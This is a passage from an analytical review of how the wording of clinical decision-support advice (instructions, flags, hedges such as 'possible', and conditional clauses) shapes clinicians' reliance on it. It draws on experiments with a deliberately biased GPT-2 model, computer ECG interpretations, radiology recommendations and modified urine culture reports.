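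Bragg and colleagues are more favourable to commands than the original conclusion was. They suggest that a command may be better when the pilot has to act at once, as in a stall, even if it sometimes leads to a wrong action. They prefer status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have very severe consequences. An automated defibrillator that tells a bystander to press the shock button is like the stall warning, because the bystander has to act at once. The decision whether to scan a stable patient for an embolism is closer to the cases where they prefer status displays, since the doctor usually has time to think.

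### A flag for violence or an instruction to call the police

The main test with clinicians is *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, by Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022). Between May and December 2021, they recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. The clinician sample is probably more trustworthy, because the researchers discarded 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts and only 15 from clinicians.

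Each participant read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose between sending medical help and contacting the police. The researchers told participants to call the police only if the man might turn violent. They randomly assigned each man's race (Caucasian or African-American) and whether the summary presented him as Muslim, so different participants read about the same emergency with different identities.

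The advice came from GPT-2, an early language model. The researchers needed only 2,000 short example sentences to train one version to suggest calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The other version suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion.

The advice took one of two forms. The instruction read, for example, "our model thinks you should call for police help". The flag read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation to that effect, and participants in the flag groups saw no flag. Each participant saw a single version of the model and a single form of advice throughout:

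| Group | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 102 | 108 |
| Instructions, unbiased model | 87 | 114 |
| Instructions, biased model | 90 | 103 |
| Flags, unbiased model | 80 | 94 |
| Flags, biased model | 79 | 97 |

Adam and colleagues measured adherence with an odds ratio. It compares the odds that a participant called the police when the model's output favoured the police with the odds when it favoured medical help, so a value of 1 means the advice had no influence. Among clinicians, the odds ratio for the biased model was 2.82 with instructions and 0.87 with flags, the latter being indistinguishable from no influence. For the unbiased model, it was 2.74 with instructions and 1.57 with flags.

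Suppose a clinician calls the police in 40% of cases when the model's output favours medical help. With an odds ratio of 2.82, she would call them in 65% of cases when the output favours the police, and with an odds ratio of 1.57, she would do so in 51%. Adam and colleagues write that instructions seemed to encourage "blind acceptance", but on these figures she would still not call the police in about a third of the cases where she was instructed to.

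The biased instructions also led to unequal treatment. Among clinicians who received them, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for an African-American man as for a Caucasian man, and 1.49 times as high for a Muslim man as for a man whose religion the summary didn't mention. The ratios were 1.12 and 0.79 with biased flags, and 0.84 and 0.85 with no advice, but none of these four differs reliably from 1.

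Participants who received no advice may have treated people equally partly because of how the summaries conveyed identity. In one summary, the man had taken no drugs or alcohol "as he is a practicing Muslim". Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a name, an accent or a photograph might have triggered prejudices that such plain statements did not.

### What the odds ratios support

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgment. They base this largely on finding a significant effect with instructions but not with flags. This does not establish that the two wordings differ in their effect. One result can just reach significance and the other just miss it even when the true effects are almost the same, so the two odds ratios need comparing directly.

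The published confidence intervals make this possible. The standard error of each odds ratio's logarithm is the width of its 95% interval on the logarithmic scale divided by 3.92. Dividing the difference between two logarithms by their combined standard error gives a z score, and a z above 1.96 is significant by the usual convention. For clinicians and the biased model:

z = (ln 2.82 − ln 0.87) / √(0.227² + 0.216²) = 1.176 / 0.313 ≈ 3.8

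The same calculation for the other comparisons gives:

| Odds ratio for | Clinicians: instruction | Flag | z | Non-experts: instruction | Flag | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the biased model | 2.82 | 0.87 | 3.8 | 3.82 | 0.99 | 5.2 |
| Following the unbiased model | 2.74 | 1.57 | 1.8 | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.2 |
| Calling police for Muslim men, biased model | 1.49 | 0.79 | 2.2 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 3.0 |
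| Calling police for African-American men, biased model | 1.54 | 1.12 | 1.2 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 1.8 |

Clinicians clearly followed the biased model less when it flagged than when it instructed. The evidence that flags reduced the disparity for Muslim men is moderate. For African-American men, the clinicians' results are compatible with no difference between the wordings. The evidence that biased instructions created disparities is stronger, because disparities by both race (z about 2.4) and religion (z about 2.1) differed between clinicians who received those instructions and clinicians who received no advice.

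The results for the unbiased model matter just as much to a designer. Non-experts followed its instructions but largely ignored its flags, so using flags removed most of the better model's influence on them. Clinicians' adherence also fell, but by an amount that chance could explain.

Part of the gap between the wordings may arise because their odds ratios compare different things. The odds ratio for instructions compares two opposite messages, "police" and "medical help", while the one for flags compares a flag with no flag. If every message were equally persuasive and a missing flag persuaded nobody, the odds ratio for flags would be the square root of the one for instructions. For clinicians and the unbiased model, that would be √2.74, or 1.66, close to the 1.57 that Adam and colleagues observed. On those assumptions, the weaker effect of the unbiased flags can be explained without any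 difference between describing and instructing.

The same adjustment does not explain the result for the biased model, because the square root of 2.82 is 1.68, still well above 0.87 (z about 2.7). A missing flag also probably gave some reassurance to participants who had seen flags on other calls, so the assumption favours the sceptic's explanation.

The reason clinicians seemed to follow unbiased flags and ignore biased ones is less clear. The difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is of borderline significance (z of about 1.95). Adam and colleagues point out that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and propose that clinicians found it unreasonable to call them that often. If so, the clinicians were reacting to the number of flags and may not have noticed any prejudice. They might have followed a model that was wrong just as often but flagged fewer calls.

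The experiment also did not score decisions as right or wrong. Both biased and unbiased models can give good or bad advice about a particular man, so adherence to the biased model is only a rough stand-in for commission errors. Without scored decisions, the two reliance rates, RAIR and RSR, cannot be calculated.

The instruction named an action and the flag named a finding, but neither contained a hedge, so the experiment does not show what effect "possible" or "consider" would have. The difference between the two wordings was perhaps smaller than it looks. Participants were told to call the police only for men who might turn violent, so a flag for violence implied calling the police almost as directly as an instruction did. That makes it more surprising that the flag had no influence in the biased groups.

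### What happens in working clinics

Trials in routine care seem to favour instructions. Kawamoto (2005) reviewed 70 studies of decision support and recorded which of 15 features each system had. The systems significantly improved clinical practice in 68% of trials. Success was more common among systems that gave recommendations than among those that gave only assessments (P = 0.0187), and the association held after adjustment for other features. "Order an HbA1c test" would be a recommendation, for example, and "HbA1c test overdue" an assessment. (HbA1c is a blood measure of long-term glucose control.)

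This method, meta-regression, identifies features that successful trials have in common. It does not compare two versions of one system, so the systems that gave recommendations may have differed in other ways, such as handling simpler tasks. A database that summarises systematic reviews includes an appraisal of the review, *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (2005). The appraisal accepted that the evidence supported the findings but warned that biases in selecting studies could have led the reviewers to miss relevant ones.

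Later analyses do not always confirm such associations. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013), a meta-regression of 162 randomised trials, found no significant benefit from providing advice automatically or at the time of care, both of which Kawamoto had linked to success. It is a poor test of recommendations against assessments, because it excluded systems that summarised patient information without giving advice. The largest association was for systems that made clinicians give a reason for overriding advice, with an odds ratio for success of 11.23, although the confidence interval ran from 1.98 to 63.72.

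In *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018) looked instead for trials that compared systems with and without a particular feature. They found 66 trials covering many features. The main result on recommendations came from only one, in which adherence to recommended practice was 0.4 percentage points lower with recommendations than without. Requiring users to respond to advice, a looser version of Roshanov's feature, changed adherence by 0.1 points, also in a single trial. Providing advice automatically did have a large benefit in these direct comparisons. Kawamoto had also found this benefit, but Roshanov and colleagues had not.

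Kawamoto's finding is therefore weaker evidence for instructing clinicians than its P value suggests. The one direct trial does not overturn it, because that trial may have tested wordings that barely differed, or a task in which the assessment made the right action obvious. For example, "HbA1c test overdue" already implies that the doctor should order the test.

Switching from instructions to descriptions also puts only a modest benefit at risk in routine care. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* cites an analysis of 122 studies in which decision support raised the share of patients receiving the desired care by 5.8 percentage points. If the switch halved that effect, about three fewer patients in every hundred would receive the desired care. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, suggest that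 low use may be one reason for such small effects, and wording cannot influence clinicians who don't read the advice.

Making advice forceful can raise its influence far above this average, but it can also delay treatment that patients need. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of an alert about prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, with a particular antibiotic, which can cause bleeding. To override the alert, prescribers had to enter and confirm a specific type of pneumonia as the reason, or else contact the pharmacist. They dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called them to recommend stopping it. The investigators ended the trial early because the alert had inappropriately delayed treatment for four patients. The alert changed what prescribers had to do as well as what they read, so the trial is evidence of the risks of forceful advice in general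 but cannot isolate the effect of an instruction.

### How both findings can hold

Clinic trials and experiments with wrong advice measure success differently. Most clinic trials count how often patients receive the care a guideline recommends, so a system scores well when clinicians follow its suggestions. The icing study deliberately supplied wrong information, and Adam and colleagues built a prejudiced model, so a display or wording could score well because it was easy to ignore. If descriptions simply have less influence than instructions, they will look worse in clinic trials and better in those experiments.

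Suppose that, in 1,000 decisions, instructions correct 30 errors and introduce 10, a net gain of 20. A description with half the influence would correct 15 and introduce 5, a net gain of 10. If the software were worse, and its instructions corrected 10 errors and introduced 30, the description would halve the net loss from 20 to 10. Weakening all advice equally therefore reduces the benefit of a useful system as well as the harm from a harmful one, even if errors are weighted by how much harm they do.

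For a useful system, then, a description works better than an instruction only if it reduces the influence of wrong advice proportionally more than that of right advice. If a system with descriptive wording corrected 24 errors and introduced 2, the net gain would rise to 22. This would happen if clinicians used the freedom a description gives them to reject mainly the bad suggestions.

The evidence that flags reduce adherence to bad advice more than to good advice is suggestive. In the experiment by Adam and colleagues, switching from instructions to flags reduced clinicians' adherence to the biased model more than to the unbiased one, but the difference has a z of only 1.4. For non-experts z is 1.2, and pooling the two samples gives 1.8, still short of the usual threshold. The icing study fits the same pattern, since both displays helped when they were right and the status display did less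 harm when it was wrong. A larger experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions from the same software could settle the question far better than either study.

A description can also be as persuasive as an instruction. The "highly sensitive" labels in the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues swayed physicians, though those physicians had little other evidence at the start. Clinicians in the crisis-line experiment, by contrast, could read about each man's behaviour and judge the danger for themselves. A description probably leaves room for judgment only when the clinician has other evidence to judge by. A doctor who can examine the patient for signs of pneumonia is better able to question "risk pattern for pulmonary embolism detected" than one who sees only a referral note.

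Descriptions can also reflect the designer's priorities. In *Owning Decisions*, the philosopher Zeiser (2024) considers it clear that recommendations presuppose value judgments the user may not share, but argues that descriptions can also make a decision less the user's own. For example, software that displays an embolism warning at a 5% risk will prompt more scans than software that displays it only at 30%. Whoever chose the threshold has already weighed missed clots against needless radiation, but the doctor sees only that the warning appeared.

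A designer may be able to use both forms. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compared recommendations with continuous support, which supplies information while the user is still deciding, among 32 professional pilots choosing where to divert a flight. Continuous support helped pilots think beyond the limits of the system, and they decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a display that tracks the patient's heart rate, oxygen level and risk factors from arrival and adds "Order CT pulmonary angiography" only later. The doctor would have had time to form her own view by then, but the pilots' faster decisions do not show that she would use it to reject a wrong instruction.

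## How clinicians read "possible", "consider" and "cannot rule out"

The crisis-line experiment did not test hedges. A hedge can reduce commission errors by signalling lower certainty only if the doctor interprets it roughly as the designer intended. If software prints "possible pulmonary embolism" whenever it estimates the risk at 10% to 30%, a doctor who takes "possible" to mean 2% will dismiss too many of these outputs, and one who takes it to mean 60% will act on them almost as readily as on "pulmonary embolism".

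### Putting numbers on the words

For *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 1986), Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked physicians, medical students and other medical professionals to give a percentage for each of 12 expressions describing the chance that a patient with an unspecified disease would have a given symptom. The three groups' median answers were almost the same. For seven of the expressions, the average answers fell in the same order as in an earlier study by other researchers, but the numbers were different. A designer can probably count on doctors to rank common hedges in the same order, but not to attach a particular percentage to any of them.

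Two groups of doctors can have the same median reading of a word even when individual doctors disagree about what it means. Suppose five doctors in one group read a word as 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, and five in another read it as 25%, 28%, 30%, 33% and 35%. Both medians are 30%. If all ten doctors order a scan when they read the probability as 40% or more, two in the first group will order it and none in the second will.

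A diagnostic hedge is also harder to interpret than the expressions in this study. Kong and colleagues did not name the disease, so the answers could not depend on how common or dangerous it was. A doctor who reads "possible pulmonary embolism" already has a view of how likely an embolism is in that patient. She may well take "possible" to mean a higher probability for someone who had a hip replacement ten days ago than for a healthy student with a sore rib.

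Each person tends to use such words consistently, though people disagree with one another about what they mean. A doctor who works with the same software for years could therefore learn how likely an embolism is when the software calls it "possible", provided she finds out how many of those embolisms were real. A locum on her first shift would know only the word's everyday meaning.

### The vocabulary of the electrocardiogram

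Electrocardiographs have printed hedged interpretations for decades. In the United States, Mason, Hancock and Gettes (2007), in *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram*, published a standard list of statements for the American Heart Association and two other cardiology bodies. They wanted it to replace the imprecise and overlapping terms in manufacturers' own lists. It has 117 primary statements, which a reader or program can extend or qualify:

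| Element | Examples | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Primary statement | "Sinus tachycardia", "atrial fibrillation" | Usually conveys a clinical meaning by itself |
| "Suggests…" | "Acute pulmonary embolism", "hypothermia" | Names a diagnosis that is likely to explain the finding |
| "Consider…" | "Acute ischemia", "normal variant" | Proposes a disorder that may go with the finding |
| Modifier | "Possible", "probable", "borderline" | Refines the statement |

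A "suggests" or "consider" statement must accompany a primary statement, and each may accompany only certain ones. For example, "suggests acute pulmonary embolism" may follow "sinus tachycardia", a fast but otherwise normal rhythm. A tracing of the woman with the new hip, whose heart is beating 112 times a minute, would probably show this rhythm. Her doctor would then see the evidence next to the suggestion, and could keep in mind that pain, fever and anxiety also make the heart beat fast.

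In "Consider CT pulmonary angiography", "consider" introduces a soft recommendation. In an electrocardiogram report, it comes before a diagnosis and expresses uncertainty about it. Evidence about one use does not necessarily apply to the other.

Mason and colleagues write that none of the modifiers changes the meaning of the core statement. That is hard to accept for "possible", since a doctor who would start treatment for "atrial fibrillation" might reasonably repeat the tracing for "possible atrial fibrillation". Their rules also bar "possible" and "probable" before "normal ECG" and before several simple measurements, such as a prolonged PR interval (a delay between two parts of the heartbeat). The rule makes sense for measurements, but it also excludes "probably normal", which might keep a doctor looking at an abnormal tracing that the program has misread.

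Neither "cannot rule out" nor "cannot exclude" is on the list, although some manufacturers' programs use such phrases. Taken literally, they convey very little. An electrocardiogram cannot rule out a pulmonary embolism in anyone, so the doctor learns something only because the program prints the phrase for some patients and not others.

The list also gives no diagnostic criteria for when a program should print each statement and no probabilities for "possible" or "probable", though Mason and colleagues hoped manufacturers would agree on criteria later. Two machines that follow the list can therefore print "possible" at different levels of risk, and a doctor who has learned what the word means on one may misread it on the other.

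### What wrong readings do to interpretation and to treatment

The main experiments on computer-read tracings compared interpretations made with and without the computer's reading, so they measure the reading's influence on clinicians, which a hedge would have to reduce. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, summarise a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues. Internal medicine residents interpreted two equally difficult sets of tracings, one with the computer's reading and one without, and two cardiologists judged whether the computer was right. When the computer was right, residents interpreted 68% of tracings correctly with its reading and 53% without it. When it was wrong, they interpreted 48% correctly with its reading and 57% without it.

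The computer's interpretation therefore raised accuracy by 15 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 9 when it was wrong. If every correct interpretation counts equally, the computer does net harm only when it is wrong on more than 15/(15 + 9), or 62.5%, of tracings. If it is wrong on 10%, hedging every reading in a way that halved its influence, whether it was right or wrong, would lose 6.75 correct interpretations per 100 tracings and save 0.45. At that error rate, the hedge would do more harm than good unless the mistakes it prevented were far more serious than the ones it caused.

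Other experiments found effects in the same direction. In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017), a single wrong proposal substantially reduced readers' accuracy and a single right one raised it. The readers' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, which is a problem for any wording that relies on doctors to know when to overrule it. Lindow and colleagues also cite a 1995 study by Hillson and colleagues in which the computer misread the rhythm on two tracings. Only 24% of primary care physicians corrected one error and 10% the other, though some of the rest might have made the same mistake unaided.

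These results concern how doctors interpreted the tracing, but *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) found that what doctors do next can change independently of their interpretation. At teaching conferences, 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a short case, took a handout from a concealed stack, interpreted the tracing and chose a treatment. Some handouts included a wrong computer reading of acute ischemia, a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle, and the others had no computer reading.

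The wrong reading had no detectable effect on how residents interpreted the tracing (P = 0.62). But 30% of residents who saw the wrong reading recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through the heart's arteries, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Among residents who read the tracing as diagnostic of ischemia, 54% recommended the procedure with the wrong reading and 25% without it.

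The computer's agreement may have made residents surer of a diagnosis they would have made anyway. A resident who was 60% sure and one who was 90% sure could both write "ischemia" on the form but choose different treatments. Or the printed reading may have made an invasive procedure easier to justify. The researchers used a single tracing, so the effect may differ in size for others. Still, an experimenter who shows doctors "possible ischemia" and asks only for their interpretation might conclude that the hedge made no difference and miss a large change in treatment.

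### Errors that reached patients

Lindow and colleagues used patients' records to study what happened after a computer misread a tracing. They collected tracings from the primary care centres of one Swedish region over six months of 2016, keeping those on which the computer had printed "atrial fibrillation" or "atrial flutter", a related rhythm. Experts judged the reading wrong in 89 of the 988 patients. Doctors had recorded their own interpretation for 77 of the 89, and in 36 of these they had accepted the mistake. Twelve patients started blood thinners because of a rhythm they did not have. None of the twelve had a major bleed on record, and five later received a correct diagnosis.

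The Swedish doctors corrected 53% of the wrong readings they interpreted, compared with 76% and 85% in two hospital studies that Lindow and colleagues cite. The doctors asked a cardiologist about nine of the wrong readings, and the answer led to a corrected diagnosis each time. If hedged wording had led them to ask a few more times, some patients could have avoided an unnecessary drug.

The effect of hedging would depend on which readings the designer hedged. The computer was wrong in 27 of 80 flutter readings (34%) and 62 of 908 fibrillation readings (7%). Hedging only the flutter readings would soften 8% of all the readings, including 30% of the errors but also 53 correct readings. The Swedish data cannot show what effect "possible atrial flutter" would have had, because the researchers did not compare hedged readings with unhedged ones. They selected reports by the name of the rhythm,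 so a report that read "possible atrial fibrillation" would also have qualified.

A larger archive comes closer to that comparison. Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues (2025), in *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, examined 159,630 tracings recorded at a Los Angeles hospital between 2011 and 2023. They compared the computer's first report with the version the reviewing physician signed, and found changes in 31.3% of them. They also tracked 69 terms and counted how often physicians deleted each one after the computer had printed it. Some of the results were:

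| Term printed by the computer | Deletions | Share deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "Atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" | 116 | 92.1% |
| "Suspect unspecified pacemaker failure" | 139 | 90.3% |
| "WPW pattern" (a sign of an extra electrical pathway) | 22 | 84.6% |
| "Anterior infarct" | 1,371 | 44.6% |
| "Inferior infarct" | 1,925 | 32.0% |
| "Sinus rhythm" | 1,245 | 4.9% |

Physicians nearly always deleted the hedged reading "suspect unspecified pacemaker failure". They also deleted more than 82% of readings of "undetermined rhythm", which means that the program could not identify the rhythm. They deleted two definite readings, "atrial tracking ventricular paced rhythm" and "WPW pattern", about as often. Chiu and colleagues think physicians deleted the first two terms because they are vague and give the physician little to act on. That may be right, but the program was apparently poor at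 reading pacemakers in general, since physicians deleted 58.2% of all pacemaker terms.

The analysis does not establish whether physicians edit hedged statements more often than definite ones. Chiu and colleagues counted terms, and a physician who changed "inferior infarct" to "possible inferior infarct" would have left the term in place. A better test would compare deletion rates for each diagnosis with and without "possible". It would also need an independent judgment of which readings were right. If a program hedges its less certain readings, those readings will be wrong more often, and physicians should delete more of them even if they ignore the hedge.

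Without that independent judgment, the trend over time is also ambiguous. Physicians changed 42.2% of reports in 2011 and 2012 but only 18.4% in 2023. Chiu and colleagues suggest that newer versions of the program made fewer mistakes, but the same trend would appear if physicians had grown used to accepting its reports.

### Honest and evasive hedges in radiology

Radiologists write hedges as well as read them, and they have argued about hedging for over a century. In *The rules of actionable reporting*, McCoubrie (2026) separates hedging from stating uncertainty. He argues that almost every scan leaves some doubt, because radiological reasoning deals in probabilities, and that a good report says where the doubt lies. He defines hedging, in the words of fellow radiologist Ferris Hall, as "an evasive statement to avoid the risk of commitment". Such a statement may be perfectly accurate, but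 McCoubrie objects that it leaves the doctor who requested the scan unsure what to do.

Reports that hedge with the same word can differ in how much they explain. For example, one invented report of a scan reads "Possible pulmonary embolism. Clinical correlation advised." Another invented report of the same scan reads "A small defect in one artery, possibly an embolism but more likely an effect of breathing during the scan. Ultrasound of the leg veins would help to decide." Both use a form of "possible", but only the second gives the reason for the doubt and a way to resolve it.

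McCoubrie describes several ways to state uncertainty well. A department can adopt a standard vocabulary, use a grading system such as BI-RADS, or discuss difficult cases at a meeting of specialists. He prefers to explain the doubt in plain sentences in the report's conclusion, as one would to a colleague, and perhaps to invite a call. Older electrocardiograph programs assemble reports from fixed statements, so they cannot explain doubt this way. Language models can, but whether they hedge more when they are more likely to be wrong is a separate question.

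He passes on a suggestion to soften most recommendations with "suggest" or "may consider", to leave the referring doctor some freedom, and to reserve direct instructions for emergencies and clear-cut findings. But later he writes that clear action steps should be explicit and not conditional, because referring doctors are more likely to follow them. The two are compatible if the radiologist hedges the finding and states the action plainly, as in "Possible small embolism. Ultrasound of the leg veins today." None of the studies here compared this approach with hedging both the finding and the action.

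Doctors may dislike firm wording and follow it anyway. In a small survey that McCoubrie cites, 18 doctors who referred patients for PET-CT scans especially disliked advice phrased as mandatory. But *Correlation of the Strength of Recommendations for Additional Imaging to Adherence Rate* (2015) found that 67.8% of patients had a CT scan within 90 days when their chest X-ray report recommended one outright, compared with 45.8% when the report left the scan to the referring doctor's clinical judgment.

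In *Factors Affecting Adherence to Outpatient Radiology Report Recommendations*, Kavandi, Wei and colleagues (2023) also examined how strongly recommendations were worded. They searched CT, ultrasound and MRI reports for "recommend" and its synonyms, which included "advise" and "consider" according to *How to Increase Outpatient Follow-Up Care*, a news summary of the study. They found 255 reports, and patients had the recommended imaging after 166 of them (65%). Of those 166 reports, 138 had strong wording and 28 did not.

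These figures, 83% for strong wording and 17% for weak, are shares of the follow-up examinations that took place, not rates of follow-up. They depend partly on how many recommendations of each kind radiologists wrote. If 200 of the 255 recommendations had been strong, for example, the follow-up rates would have been 69% for strong wording and 51% for weak. The researchers still report that follow-up was significantly more frequent after strong wording (P = 0.009). According to Radiology Business, they advise radiologists to write "strongly recommended" for follow-up they consider mandatory.

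Radiologists presumably write more firmly about a mass than about a faint shadow, and the referring doctor also reads the description of the mass. Because the wordings were not assigned at random, some of the difference in follow-up would remain even if every report used the same verb. The phrase "strongly recommended" would carry information about the patient if radiologists followed the advice to use it for mandatory follow-up, but it would soon stop being informative if they used it for every finding.

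### Hedges that clinicians add to AI drafts

Clinicians now also edit hedges written by software. Ambient documentation systems listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician revises and signs. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026), Zhou, Guo and colleagues compared the draft and signed versions of 62,811 sections of outpatient notes at University of California Health. They searched both versions for 536 hedging terms and focused on passages that clinicians had reworded.

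When editing the draft passages, clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms and added 10,381. They added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. Three reviewers labelled each term by whether it made a statement more or less certain. Among the 6,568 sections where edits changed such terms, 52% became less certain on balance and 38% became more certain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make drafts less certain.

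Much of the increase in hedging terms may come from longer text. The reworded passages grew by 43%, from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, while the number of hedging terms rose by 49%. There were 2.9 hedging terms per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after. Longer text would also have pushed the certainty scores towards uncertainty, because 386 of the 536 terms counted as less certain and only 46 as more certain.

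The list of terms is also broad enough to include "or" and "if", which appear in eight of the ten most common substitutions. A clinician who changes "or" to "if" is usually changing the logic of a sentence, not revising her confidence in a diagnosis.

Direct swaps between probability words are better evidence, because they barely change the length. Clinicians replaced "likely" with "possibly" 71 times and with "possible" 20 times. Neither reverse swap was among the ten most common, so each happened at most 19 times. So when clinicians changed a probability word, they more often weakened it, but these are few edits for so many notes.

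Zhou and colleagues cite interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and wanted drafts to be more cautious by default. This preference is not evidence that cautious wording prevents mistakes. Each draft summarised a conversation the clinician had just had, so she could correct it from memory, whereas diagnostic software may tell her something she does not already know. Her edits show which words she is willing to sign, but the next doctor to open the record sees only "possibly" and has to guess how likely she thought the diagnosis was.

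## Adding a condition to the advice: evidence from test reports and alerts

A condition requires the clinician to check something, unlike a hedge such as "possible", which indicates roughly how certain the advice is. To follow "Consider CT pulmonary angiography if the Wells score is above 4", she has to calculate the score, then consider the scan only if the score is above 4. The condition can screen out wrong advice only if she does both.

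Much of the evidence comes from laboratory and radiology reports, because a hospital can change the text that accompanies a test result and then measure what doctors do.

### How a condition can fail

The check can go wrong in at least four ways:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The reader assumes the fact is true | The doctor reasons that the software would not have mentioned a scan if the score were low |
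| The fact is vague | "Consider CT pulmonary angiography if clinically indicated" |
| Everyone already knows the fact is true | "…if the patient has had recent surgery", for a woman whose record shows a hip replacement ten days ago |
| The reader skips the clause | The doctor sees "CT pulmonary angiography" and orders it |

A doctor may order a scan without working out the Wells score either because they skipped the condition in the advice or because they read it and assumed it was met. The hospital's records look the same in both cases, but the two problems need different remedies. Putting the condition first ("If the Wells score is above 4, consider…") might help doctors who would otherwise skip it, but it does not help those who read it and assume it is met.

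### Bacteria in the urine

Many older people have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms, a condition called asymptomatic bacteriuria. American guidelines advise against treating it, except in pregnancy and before certain urological procedures (Belk, Hammond and colleagues, 2023, *Effect of microbiology comment nudging on antibiotic use in asymptomatic bacteriuria*). A laboratory report of a positive culture for such a patient is correct, but a doctor who reads it as a diagnosis of infection and prescribes antibiotics makes much the same mistake as one who follows wrong advice.

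Clinicians often prescribe unnecessary antibiotics to patients who have bacteria in their urine but no symptoms. In *A Statewide Quality Initiative to Reduce Unnecessary Antibiotic Treatment of Asymptomatic Bacteriuria* (Vaughn, 2023), 4,134 of 14,572 patients with a positive urine culture had no symptoms, and 76.8% of those patients received antibiotics.

A report could therefore advise doctors to treat only patients who have symptoms. Suppose 100 patients have positive cultures, 38 with an infection and 62 without. The table shows what would happen under invented assumptions about how doctors respond to this conditional advice. Checking for symptoms finds them in 90% of the infected patients and, because records are imperfect and symptoms ambiguous, in 20% of the others.

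| What doctors do | Infections treated (of 38) | Patients treated needlessly (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every positive culture | 38 | 62 |
| All check for symptoms | 34 | 12 |
| Half check, half assume symptoms | 36 | 37 |
| All check for a sign found in 90% of infected patients and 85% of the rest | 34 | 53 |

The last row is realistic. None of the 204 patients in the study by Belk and colleagues had symptoms of infection, yet about 85% tested positive for an enzyme that white blood cells release, and 63% had a raised white cell count in their urine. A doctor who relied on these urine tests to decide whether such patients had an infection would usually conclude that they did. Doctors in the study were less likely to stop antibiotics within 72 hours if the patient had white cells in the urine (adjusted odds ratio 0.5).

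### Call the laboratory if you suspect an infection

Leis and colleagues tried a conditional report in 2014 with hospital patients who had no urinary catheter. As Belk and colleagues describe it, the laboratory withheld positive urine culture results and instead told doctors that most such cultures represent asymptomatic bacteriuria. It asked them to call "if you strongly suspect that your patient has developed a urinary tract infection". Doctors treated 48% of patients without the change and 12% with it.

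Daley and colleagues (2018) then tested a similar text in a randomised trial, also among inpatients without catheters. The text began "This POSITIVE urine culture may represent asymptomatic bacteriuria or urinary tract infection." It then added the condition "If urinary tract infection is suspected clinically, please call the microbiology laboratory". Doctors who called could get the bacterial species and the antibiotics likely to work against it, both of which the standard report gives automatically.

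Treatment was appropriate in 44 of 55 cases (80%) with the modified report and 29 of 55 (53%) with the standard one, a difference that chance would rarely produce (P = 0.002). "Appropriate" meant treating patients who had an infection and not treating the others, so doctors could not score well just by prescribing less.

The trial is good evidence for the modified report as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of the conditional wording because the report differed from the standard one in two ways. It included a reminder that the patient might have no infection, and it omitted the details doctors needed to choose an antibiotic, which they had to phone for. Some doctors may have checked for symptoms because of the conditional wording. Others may have decided that calling was too much trouble, or taken the missing details as a sign that the laboratory considered the result unimportant.

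### The same text in nursing homes

The same research group tested the text in long-term care, randomising 100 positive cultures from eight facilities in St. John's, Canada (Rehan, Pratt and colleagues, 2022, *Modified reporting of positive urine cultures to reduce treatment of asymptomatic bacteriuria*). A geriatrician decided from the records which patients had an infection, looking for fever; urgent, frequent or painful urination; or pain over the bladder or kidneys.

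| | Standard report | Modified report |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment overall | 25 of 49 (51%) | 31 of 51 (61%) |
| Infections treated | 17 of 19 | 18 of 19 |
| Patients without symptoms left untreated | 8 of 30 | 13 of 32 |

The overall difference of 10 points could easily be due to chance (P = 0.33). Rehan and colleagues had planned for an improvement as large as the one in hospitals, so the trial was too small to detect a more modest one. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 51% to 61% would require about 380 cultures in each group. The text therefore probably works less well in nursing homes than it did in hospital, but the result does not show that it fails there.

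The researchers counted a call to the laboratory as a failure of the modified report. That seems harsh, because the report included an invitation to call if the doctor suspected an infection, and 19 of the 51 patients had one. The paper gives three different counts of the calls, but only 29 is consistent with its breakdown of the 51 cases, which lists 22 with no call.

After the calls, treatment was inappropriate in 13 of the 29 cases. Since only one infection in the modified group went untreated, at least 12 of the 13 must have been patients without symptoms whose doctors got the details and prescribed anyway. Doctors treated another six or seven patients without symptoms and never called, so they chose a drug without the laboratory's guidance.

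In most of these cases, doctors seem to have read the condition and decided that it held. "Suspected clinically" does not define the grounds for suspicion, so doctors must decide for themselves, and Belk and colleagues list altered mental status among the reasons doctors treat bacteria that need no treatment. A doctor could easily suspect an infection in a confused nursing home resident who cannot describe her symptoms. Rehan and colleagues suggest that prescribers in long-term care may believe more strongly in treatment, which a reworded report does not change. A text that listed the signs the geriatrician used would be less open to interpretation, but the trial did not test such a text.

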